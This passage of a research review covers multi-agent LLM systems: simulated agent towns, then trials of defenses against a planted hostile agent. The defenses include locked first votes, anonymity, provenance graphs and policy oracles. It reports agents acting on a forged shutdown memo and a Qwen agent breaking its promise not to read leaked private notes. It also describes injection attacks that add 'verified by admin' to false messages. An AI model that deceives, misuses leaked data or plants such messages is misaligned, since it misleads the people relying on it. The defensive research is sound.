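Emergence AI, a New York company that develops agents, had begun a more controlled study on 29 June. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight simulated towns with the same starting conditions and the same ten agent profiles. In each of seven towns, all ten agents ran on a single model, while the eighth town used a mix of models. Inc. Russia reports that most towns lasted 16 days, but the one built on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy. Only seven towns remained for the later tests.

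On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo attributed to the town's administration. It described a plan by human lawmakers to shut down leading AI systems, including the agents' own world. No agents in any world checked the claim before acting on it. The Gemini agents passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the memo, with the required support of at least 70% of them, and spent days preparing for the shutdown. Because all the agents received the memo at once, this case is more like a slanted brief than one agent persuading its neighbours.

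In the DeepSeek world, a false claim survived its correction. Agents investigated and published a rebuttal after 2 hours and 45 minutes, compared with two days in the Claude world. Qubit reports that the DeepSeek agents still treated the shutdown as real more than 500 times over the next five days, including 56 times by the agent that had published the rebuttal. That is about average for a group of ten, so disproving the claim apparently didn't make this agent any less likely to repeat it.

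The 500 mentions may be a small share of the DeepSeek world's activity. The whole experiment involved more than 850,000 calls to the models. If each mention was a separate call and the DeepSeek world made a typical number of calls, one or two in every hundred treated the threat as real. Counting how often agents cited the rebuttal would show whether the rebuttal or the claim of a threat had more influence.

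Memory probably helped the false claim last, because a rebuttal adds a new message to the shared context without removing the old one. An earlier test, in which the researchers sent malicious messages to the seven surviving worlds, fits this explanation. Agents in every world recognised the danger and warned others, but none removed the material afterwards. Three Mistral agents saved parts of it in their long-term notes as useful documentation, and a Gemini agent tried to reopen a malicious link 46 hours after the campaign ended. Techno-Science notes that a check made right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

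The spread of harmless phrases is some of the clearest evidence that one agent can influence a whole group. Qubit reports that in every world, a single agent coined an expression that the others adopted within days. Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers who", a warning that misdeeds would eventually have consequences, 4,927 times. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read", meaning a check by an outsider, 1,472 times. Copying is a likelier explanation there than agents coming up with the phrase independently, because they didn't all share one model. But an agent gives up nothing by repeating a phrase, so these counts aren't evidence that one agent could change the others' decisions as easily.

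On the thirteenth day of the study, the researchers released a tool for searching other agents' private notes and stated openly that it came from a security breach. No GPT-5.5 agent used it to read another's notes, and within six minutes one had publicly promised not to. That promise may have influenced the others, or they might have refused anyway. A Qwen agent also announced that it wouldn't look at others' notes, but then did so six times. In the Gemini world, nine agents ran 185 searches, of which one agent ran 140.

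Some agents that took dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted actions a day among copies of their own model almost stopped when they shared a world with other models. This suggests that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour, but the researchers ran each world only once and warn that the results can't show how often any effect occurs. The ten agents in a world influence one another, so they don't provide ten independent results. A difference between two worlds could come from their models or from one chance message in the first few days, and finding out which would require repeated runs of each world.

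## Trials of independent answers, dissent and robust aggregation

The agents on OpenAI's shared board and in Emergence AI's towns could read each other's messages before forming their own views. A system's owner can instead control when agents first see each other's work, which parts they see, and how to combine their answers into one decision. Researchers have tried most of these changes, but often one at a time and without a planted agent.

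### One protocol, applied to the two suppliers

Suppose the firm wants to protect its choice from the one agent in five that is set on supplier B. Each agent first receives the original bids, prices and delivery records, not another agent's summary. It then privately names a supplier and lists the lines in the records that support its choice. Software locks the five answers so that no agent can change its answer after reading something else. Four agents choose A and one chooses B.

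Next, the software sends every agent all five sets of reasons, including its own, in random order and without names. An agent may change its answer only by citing a line in the records that it had not used before. The planted agent argues that A's price excludes freight and cites a line that does appear in A's bid. One benign agent switches to B because of that line, so the vote is now three to two for A. The firm set the final rule in advance. If the locked votes and the revised votes favour the same supplier, that supplier wins. Otherwise, a person decides.

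Locking the answers before discussion limits the planted agent to its own vote in the first count, because it can't persuade anyone beforehand. In the earlier voting example, a group that voted before hearing the planted agent was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a group that voted afterwards. Exchanging reasons helps when one agent has noticed something that the other four missed, but it is worth including only if it corrects more errors than it creates.

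### Private first answers

In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard debate, one agent drafts an answer and the others respond in turn. The researchers noticed that later agents often just improved the first draft, so they tested two alternatives on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, using three agents built on Llama 3 8B. In "All-Agents Drafting", every agent writes its own answer before the discussion starts. In "Collective Improvement", the agents also start with private answers but never hold a discussion, and in each later round they see only the solutions from the previous round. All-Agents Drafting raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, and Collective Improvement raised it by 7.4.

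Another version let agents share their reasoning but not their final answers, and it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Hiding final answers to reduce conformity may therefore make the group less accurate. This version also made the agents' answers more alike, whereas private drafts made them more varied. Variety alone doesn't explain the gains, because prompting agents to be critical produced answers as varied as those from Collective Improvement but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

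These results come from one small model and one set of questions, with no hostile agent. Becker and colleagues' 2026 experiments with false passages are a closer test. They suggest that separate answers protect a group best when the bad source has reached only a minority of its agents.

### What discussion adds to a vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority answers of three agents before and after debate. The agents first answered alone, then read each other's reasoning over two rounds of debate and voted again. The study tested ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on everyday reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on everyday reasoning. The table shows six of the ten combinations.

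| Group | Everyday reasoning | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
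| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Many of these changes are too small to trust, because the standard errors range from about 1 to 4 points. The most consistent losses occurred when two Llama agents worked with one Mistral agent. Discussion lowered this group's accuracy by 7 to 8 points on every task, about twice the loss of three Llama agents. Mistral was much weaker than Llama, scoring 34% on mathematics on its own against Llama's 76%. A benign but weak agent can evidently do some of the same damage as a planted one.

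Discussion did help some groups with one strong member. The group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on mathematics, perhaps because GPT-4o mini persuaded the other two. But when GPT-4o mini was grouped with two Mistral agents, discussion lowered the group's accuracy on all three tasks. GPT-4o mini alone scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on those tasks, so adding the weaker models would have brought little or no gain.

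Longer discussions don't seem to solve the problem. As Kaesberg and colleagues increased the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten, accuracy tended to fall slightly. It tended to rise slightly when they added agents instead.

### Removing names

Agents in a debate usually see which answer is their own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the effect of these labels on groups of five copies of one model, in which each agent saw one peer's answer. When two copies disagree, neither is more likely to be right on average, so an agent should adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. When the researchers removed the labels and randomised the order of the two answers, it adopted the peer's answer in 51% and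 kept its own in 49%. The labels pushed agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of five models with four tests.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this. The standard prompt showed the agent its own answer and then asked it to update that answer considering the other agents' opinions, while the anonymous prompt asked it to consider both answers. Some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance. Without labels, an agent can't tell its own answer from an identical copy's, so any preference for its own answer should average out to zero. Gaps of up to 16 points remained, which gives an idea of the noise.

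Removing the labels reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but gave up a wrong answer for a peer's right one only 14.9% less often.

Overall accuracy nonetheless hardly changed in Choi and colleagues' experiments. A rough calculation suggests this is because removing labels helps only on questions where the copies disagree. If one of the two answers is right in every disagreement, their figures imply that the agent ended up right in about 62% of disagreements with labels and 77% without them, a gain of 15 points. If the copies disagree on a tenth of the questions, each agent's overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points, and the group's vote may change by even less.

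Names can also carry useful information. To test this, Choi and colleagues gave one agent the persona of a doctor and another that of a general assistant. Removing the labels made other agents a third less likely to adopt the doctor's answers, from 52% to 35%, and reduced adoption of the assistant's answers by the same proportion. But the two personas were about equally accurate, so the test can't show what a group loses by removing names when one member knows more. In the supplier protocol, an agent with special access to the delivery system could attach the relevant records, so the others could judge the evidence without knowing who found it.

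Anonymity is unlikely to stop a planted agent that argues well. Ko and colleagues' judge read unattributed opinions and still sided with hostile majorities. Removing names also prevents agents from noticing that the same peer is wrong every time. The software can track each agent's errors instead, but Abedini and colleagues' experiments with trust scores showed that an attacker can exploit a good record.

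### A record of being right

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured how a group's past record affects conformity. They gave one agent multiple-choice reasoning questions, both alone and after six scripted peers had all given the same answer. In one condition, the peers were wrong and had no history with the agent. In another, they had answered earlier questions correctly before getting the last one wrong. The table shows how often the agent then gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly alone.

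| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers, earlier answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |

A good record made the peers more persuasive for four of the five models, by 2 to 30 points. Starting each decision with an empty transcript would help here, because the agent would then have no record to base its trust on. Removing names would not help, because all six peers had the same record.

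Distrust can be harmful too. When the peers had been wrong on earlier questions but were all right on the last one, the agents still gave wrong answers to 27–70% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues attribute this to doubt about the peers, but a transcript full of wrong answers might also lead a model to produce another one.

### Assigned dissent

Weng and colleagues note that in experiments with people, a single person who challenges the majority can greatly reduce the pressure to conform. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that language models respond similarly, since their judge did much better when one of its five peers was benign than when none were.

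However, that benign peer was trying to answer correctly, and often did. A dissenter that the owner has told to disagree will argue for a wrong answer whenever the group is right. Its objections help only if the other agents can tell sound objections from invented ones, and if they could do that reliably, the planted agent would not be a problem.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested a form of dissent by showing agents a final answer and asking whether they wanted to replace it. The agents challenged 99% of irrelevant answers and 75% of wrong answers taken from a different model. But when they challenged answers from their own group's debates, the replacements were no better overall, and on reasoning tasks they were worse in 3% of cases. Huang and colleagues' Challenger prompt worked much better, but that result was on code, which agents can check.

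Showing the agents the discussion that led to the answer also reduced the rate at which they challenged it, by 10% overall and by 60% on StrategyQA. An owner who wants a second opinion should therefore give the reviewer the original records and the proposed answer, but not the discussion.

Weng and colleagues also tried to encourage independence with personas written for that purpose and with a step in which the agent reflects on its answer, though they describe both as preliminary. In the supplier protocol, a reflecting agent could compare its revised answer with its locked one and explain what had changed. The rule that a revision must cite new evidence would make this comparison compulsory, but it doesn't seem to have been tested separately. A planted agent could exploit the rule by supplying genuine lines that prove nothing.

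### Voting, consensus and groups that never finish

The owner can settle the group's final answer by counting the agents' votes or by requiring consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2 points on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8 points. Among the reasoning tasks, voting's advantage was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA. On the mysteries, the small model had trouble following the instructions in consensus debates. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them, and the large advantage disappeared.

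Consensus did better on reading questions where the right response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer. It may therefore suit decisions in which "neither supplier" is a real option. *L-MAD*'s opposite results for small and large models suggest that the model matters as much as the type of task.

A group that must agree may never decide. In 600 runs of Berdoz and colleagues' number game without bad agents, groups built on Qwen3 14B reached a valid agreement 67.4% of the time and groups built on Qwen3 8B 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Adding one to four bad agents to eight benign ones lowered success further, mostly because groups ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number. With 25 runs for each number of bad agents, those success rates are uncertain by up to nearly 20 percentage points either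 way.

The rules of the game probably contributed to these delays. A run ended when two thirds of all the agents, including the bad ones, voted to stop. With four bad agents among twelve, all eight benign agents had to vote to stop if the bad ones refused. The prompt that warned of bad agents was also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the benign agents. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for the bad agent to agree.

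A firm can avoid most of these delays by having ordinary software count the votes at a deadline. If first answers are locked, there will always be votes to count.

### Confidence that anyone can claim

A simple majority vote gives careful and careless agents the same weight. Confidence-weighted voting instead weights each vote by the confidence the agent reports. Suppose three benign agents choose A with a confidence of 0.6 each, while a fourth mistakenly chooses B with 0.9. The planted agent also chooses B and claims 1.0. B wins by 1.9 to 1.8, although three of the five agents chose A, because those three reported their doubts honestly and so counted for less.

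The damage is greater if the system favours the most confident answers instead of adding up the weights, because one agent that overstates its confidence can then outrank all the others. Lee and colleagues showed this with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that selects answers by agents' reported confidence. In most of their tests, each group had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

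For comparison, the paper also tested its own filtering method, in which the agents that receive an answer rate it. In these tests, each agent solved the problem itself before rating an answer, and it could discard up to three answers in each of six rounds. The table gives results for fully connected groups of seven agents. Its last two columns show how often the majority of all seven was right at the end.

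| Test | Strong model | Strong agents before the exchange | Claimed confidence | Receivers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The HMMT groups had three adversaries and no weaker agents. Performance collapsed when agents trusted the confidence that others claimed, even in groups built on a leading model of 2026. The receivers' ratings prevented this collapse and worked about as well in networks with fewer connections.

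The method made communication much safer, but the groups did only slightly better than a single strong agent had done before the exchange, and sometimes did worse. In the HMMT test, four of the seven agents were strong, and all four solved every problem at the start. A plain vote on the first answers, with no communication, would therefore have been right every time. After six rounds of filtering and revision, the group was right 93.3% of the time.

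The adversary was also easy to recognise. It repeated stored answers that a weak model had given to other questions, so its messages often had nothing to do with the problem. Lee and colleagues list testing only this type of attack as a limitation. A planted agent that argues for a plausible wrong answer would be harder to filter out. They also note that an overconfident agent can discard correct answers because it rates its own wrong answer higher.

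### What isolation costs

Defenses that make agents less likely to accept bad arguments also make them less likely to accept good ones. Weng and colleagues measured both effects using scripted peers that had not interacted with the agent before and either all gave the right answer or all gave a wrong one.

| Model | Wrong alone, corrected by right peers | Right alone, misled by wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
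| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |

The models that best resisted wrong peers also tended to ignore right ones, though larger models generally made better use of their peers. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 29% of its peers' corrections and 10% of their errors, while Qwen2 7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

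These figures allow a rough estimate of when listening to peers improves accuracy. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time alone, and its peers' errors are unrelated to its own. For Llama 3.1 405B, unanimous peers raise accuracy by 0.2 × 29%, or 5.8 points, when they are right and lower it by 0.8 × 10%, or 8 points, when they are wrong. Listening therefore improves accuracy on average if unanimous peers are right more than 8/(8 + 5.8), or 58%, of the time. For Qwen2 7B, the same calculation gives 79%. A planted agent makes what the others hear less reliable, which strengthens the case for isolation, but if benign peers are usually right and the agent is discerning, isolation loses good corrections.

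Collecting independent answers also takes more computing. Five private answers to the supplier question take five model calls instead of one, and a round of revision brings the total to ten. Lee and colleagues' method needs n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, because every agent rates and revises in each round. With seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. The extra answers help less if the agents make the same mistakes, and using different models only partly prevents this.

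### Which answers software can compare

Every rule for combining separate answers needs a way to tell whether two of them agree. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, numbers, and decisions such as "A or B", which is one reason most of these trials use them. Lee and colleagues explicitly limit their method to problems with one objectively right answer.

Supplier reports are harder to combine because two agents can recommend A in different words and for incompatible reasons. The firm can ask each agent to fill in separate fields, such as the chosen supplier, total price and expected delivery date. Software can then take the majority choice of supplier and the median price. This covers only the points the firm thought to include, and the combined result may be inconsistent. For example, the majority might choose A while the median price comes from agents pricing B, so the software should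 combine prices separately for each supplier.

A long piece of writing or a design may have no useful fields to compare. The owner then needs a judge to choose between the versions, and a persuasive version may sway the judge. Programs are easier to compare, because the owner can run several on the same inputs and look for differences in their output.

Pipelines rarely produce separate answers to the same question because each agent does a different job. The firm could have two agents independently extract the facts from the bids and stop the pipeline if their lists differ, without duplicating the later steps. Tasks that change something outside the system need another precaution. For example, five agents can each propose an order to a supplier, but the system should send only one.

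## Trials of provenance and verification checks

Private first answers and careful vote counting limit a planted agent's influence without anyone examining its claims. Developers can also check those claims before other agents rely on them, but different checks establish different things. Suppose an agent in the supplier debate receives the message "Supplier A failed a safety audit in March."

| Question | What can answer it | What remains unknown |
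|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A cryptographic signature on the message | Whether the sender is honest or well informed |
| Did anyone alter it? | The same signature, which stops matching if the text changes | Whether the original text was right |
| What supports it? | A provenance record, which lists the claim's source, its evidence and the agents that passed it on | Whether the source is right |
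| Is it true? | A comparison with independent evidence, such as the auditor's register | Whether that evidence is right |

When OpenAI's agents signed messages on their shared board, the signatures could answer only the first two questions.

### Five mentions and one source

By the end of the supplier debate, all five agents mention the failed audit. Agent 1 found it in a trade newsletter. Agent 2 quotes agent 1, and agent 3 took it from a summary of agent 1's message. Agent 4 cites agents 2 and 3. Agent 5 cites a news site that copied the newsletter. If each claim links to the text it came from, software can follow the links back to text that no agent wrote. Here it reaches the newsletter and the news site, and checking the news site's source shows that all five mentions come from the newsletter.

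The difference matters to an agent that treats its peers' statements as evidence. Suppose 10% of suppliers fail their audits, and the newsletter is three times as likely to report a failure that happened as one that didn't. The odds that A failed start at 1 to 9, and one report raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. An agent that mistakes the five mentions for five independent reports multiplies the starting odds by 3⁵, or 243, and puts the probability that A failed at 96%.

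Counting web addresses isn't enough to verify a claim, because an attacker can publish the same story on five sites. A link back to an earlier message shows only that the message may have influenced the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates influence from support. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

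Provenance records differ in how they arise. The software that runs the agents can log which messages an agent received, but finding out whether the agent relied on one of them takes inference, for example by rerunning the agent without that message. An agent's own statement of its sources is the weakest kind of record, since it may cite a passage that the agent didn't use or that doesn't support its claim.

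### How one falsehood spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a single false claim through groups of three or four agents built with six common software frameworks. (Xie and Zhu also worked on *Who's the Mole?*, the study of covert agents.) They put the claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the standing instructions of the agent that first received the group's work. They counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on the claim, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

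| Arrangement | How the claim spread | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent at a time | LangChain 89%, MetaGPT 100% |
| Star | A jump once the hub adopted it | LangGraph 100%, CrewAI 100% |
| Mesh (all share one conversation) | Almost everyone within three messages | AutoGen 100%, CAMEL 100% |

Several groups included a reviewer, which didn't reliably stop the spread. But colleagues normally take a notice about a data source on trust, and the agents may have had no way to check it. The test shows that groups readily pass on a plausible instruction, not that they would accept any falsehood.

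Where the claim started made a large difference in the star network, as it did in Abedini and colleagues' experiments. When Xie and colleagues gave the claim to a worker instead of the hub, it reached an average of 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. Both averages are below the 25% that one worker makes up in a group of four, so that worker must often have failed to repeat the claim, unless the measure leaves it out.

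To describe the curve, they adapted a model of how diseases spread:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The recovery rate, δ, is the share of that probability lost in each round as agents forget or correct the claim. The transmission rate, β, is the probability that a peer holding the claim passes it on in one round. The product over the peers that agent i reads is the probability that none of them passes the claim to it.

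For a fully connected group of five, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, the equation predicts that if one agent starts with the claim, 49% of the group will hold it after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to adopt the claim.

These values come from a test in which agents passed along a meaningless code word, so β measures how readily they copied text rather than believed it. The equation fitted real attacks less well, with a mean squared error of 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

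Xie and colleagues also derive a warning rule from their model, which predicts that a claim held by few agents will spread if βρ exceeds δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a fully connected group and 2 in a star. In a one-way chain ρ is 0, so the rule predicts no growth, yet the code word reached 92% of agents in the chain they tested. The rule describes growth sustained by loops, but an error can travel the length of a chain in a single pass. The rule, which they describe as a heuristic, would therefore give false reassurance about pipelines.

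### Wording and delay

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted one false message without changing the agents' instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the error appeared in the finished work. The tasks were data analysis, competition mathematics and science questions that required looking up a fact.

Plainly worded messages rarely succeeded in more than 12% of runs, although they reached 47% for MetaGPT on mathematics. Adding a phrase such as "verified by admin", or presenting the same falsehood as an urgent security fix, raised success to 77–100% in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, CrewAI, success was 32–52%. Ko and colleagues found no consistent benefit from telling adversaries to stress their credibility, but those adversaries were arguing for an answer, whereas a note that an administrator has approved something also implies that the agent needn't check it.

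Delay makes correction harder because later work builds on the error. If an early agent names the wrong data source, the next may write code for it and another may test that code. A late correction then conflicts with everything they produced. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step, an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work, respectively, were already contaminated.

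That measure would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately, because it counts the errors written before the intervention. It therefore shows how much work needs redoing rather than how strongly the group resists correction. A better test would insert the same correction at different steps and compare how often the final work was correct.

### Sending contradicted claims back

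The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is software that sits between the agents and keeps a "lineage graph". This graph stores every claim with its source, its time, whether the software has confirmed it, and which other claims it supports or contradicts.

Suppose an agent writes "A's price is lower than B's, but A failed its audit in March." The software splits the message into two claims, and a small language model compares each one with the confirmed claims. The price comparison follows from the bids, so the software labels it green and lets it through. The audit claim neither follows from the confirmed claims nor contradicts them, so the software labels it yellow, meaning uncertain. A claim that contradicted a confirmed one would be red.

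The system handles yellow claims according to its setting. "Speed" forwards them with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. "Balanced" verifies only those from influential agents, such as ones that summarise or decide. "Strict" verifies them all, by retrieving evidence and asking a language model to judge it. A claim that passes becomes confirmed, one that fails turns red, and one the evidence can't settle stays yellow.

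If the auditor's register shows that A passed, the software marks the audit claim red. It then holds back the whole message, returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence, and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the red claims and sends the rest.

Xie and colleagues tested this on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, one framework for each arrangement. They compared it with three alternatives. In self-review, each agent rereads its own message before sending it. AGrail judges whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks only whether one agent may hand over to another. The table shows averages across frameworks, tasks and types of attack.

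| Defence | Work free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

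The two middle columns are best read together because AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the error out of the result by preventing any usable result. The lineage graph can remove one claim and keep the rest of the message, which probably explains much of its advantage.

In a separate comparison, undefended runs used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds, and only 2% of them avoided the error. Compared with those runs, however, Speed uses roughly three times as many tokens and Strict nearly eight times as many.

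Detection alone had almost no effect. When Xie and colleagues let the software label claims but not block or return them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, though the labelling used 35,000 tokens. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40% of runs avoided the error, and results varied widely between runs.

In LangGraph, the Speed setting did worse than its average when the false message claimed official authority, keeping the error out of only 58% of runs. When the message was presented as a security fix, all three settings kept the error out of 77% of runs, so verifying more claims did not help in that case.

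The Speed setting verifies nothing new, so it can block a claim only if the confirmed record already contradicts it. Since Speed succeeded overall, the attacks must often have contradicted that record. The stricter settings also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A firm whose records don't mention A's audit would have less protection, because Speed would forward the claim with a warning.

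The checking models also make mistakes. On human-labelled claims, the small model that assigns the colours was right 71% of the time and wrongly passed 2.3% of unsupported claims as green. GPT-4o mini was right 79% of the time but wrongly passed 20.5% of unsupported claims. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, so they are imprecise, but they support using a cautious model for the first screening. The verification stage relies on GPT-4o mini, though it also has retrieved evidence.

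### Labels that travel with a claim

An approach that takes fewer resources is to pass on each claim with a description of its support and let the recipient judge it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested this in pipelines of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them.

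In the ordinary pipeline, each agent received the previous agent's text and wrote a "verified summary" for the next, although nothing had been verified. In the other version, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these with the claim. The trial used five small models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some pipelines used one model throughout, while others ran all five in a fixed order. The table describes the text after the fifth agent.

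| | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original claim | 63% | 97% | 31% | 96% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

When agents pass each other only text, a pipeline can turn an uncertain claim into a detailed story, or into its opposite, even if no agent is hostile. In the pipeline that mixed different models, the largest change came at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of unsupported additions rose from 15% to 47%. The order of the models never varied, so the increase could be due to Mistral itself or to the text it received.

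The record may explain only part of the improvement. Agents in the record version had to fill in a form with a field for the claim, which encourages copying, while the others had to write a summary, which encourages rewording. In the mixed pipeline, the first three agents preserved the claim's meaning every time with no measurable drift, which suggests they were copying it. A control with the same form but no support status, source, evidence or history would separate the two effects. Cao and Dou leave tests of the individual components to future work.

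The system keeps claims unchanged but doesn't verify or block them, so a rumour about A's audit would still reach the fifth agent, marked as unsupported. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent choosing a supplier would take the mark into account.

Agents also damaged the provenance records they were supposed to pass on. In the mixed pipeline, Mistral returned complete provenance in only 65% of cases. The next agent scored 99.9%, but Cao and Dou compare each agent's record with the one that agent received, so a high score doesn't show that a claim's record stayed complete through the whole pipeline. In pipelines that used one model throughout, the rates at the five stages were between 84% and 94%. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would have kept a complete record at every stage. Ordinary software can avoid this loss by storing the record separately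 and giving the agents only a reference number.

### Permission instead of trust

An owner who can't make agents judge claims correctly can still limit what the agents do afterwards. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a four-part pipeline for this purpose in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor written in ordinary code passes each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor in turn. The executor can change a database of 1,000 email records. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe.

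Before acting, the executor can apply two checks. It can require a signed, single-use token that proves the validator approved this particular task. It can also query a "policy oracle", a program that decides whether the action is allowed, without using the validator's reasoning.

For the main attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and held the key for signing tokens. These are the results for the unsafe tasks:

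| Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy oracle only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token failed to stop the attacker because the attacker could sign a genuine one. In the paper's words, a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key or tries to reuse an old approval, but the experiment didn't include such attackers.

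The policy oracle's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The oracle first used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it could hardly be wrong. They then wrote a separate list of permitted actions and resources without using those labels, and the oracle again blocked every unsafe task. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, and the two agreed on all 60, whereas a real firm's rules will have gaps.

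In another attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. This never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did make the validator reject many safe ones. With the executor's checks switched on, the system blocked 49% of the safe tasks. An attacker could therefore stop much of the system's work without getting anything approved. Safin and colleagues added an "observer", an extra model call that deletes claims of prior approval before the validator reads them. This cut false blocking to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy oracle stopped those.

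A policy works well for actions that are clearly allowed or forbidden. The firm choosing a supplier could use one to block payments above a limit or orders to companies that never submitted a bid. But A and B are both permitted suppliers, so no such rule would stop a planted agent from persuading the group to choose B.

### Counting untrusted steps

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses a claim's route as a warning sign. The system monitors a single agent that uses tools, traces each value in a proposed action to its origin, and counts how many untrusted sources in a row lie behind it. A source is untrusted if outsiders can write to it, as with incoming email.

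If an agent paying a supplier's deposit takes the account number from a web page whose address the user supplied, the count of outside sources is one. If the agent found that address in an email, the count is two, because an outsider could have chosen both the page and the number on it. Sequeira and colleagues regard a count of two or more as typical of an attacker passing a value through several sources to disguise its origin. The rule-based version of their detector issues a warning when the count exceeds the highest seen in normal work.

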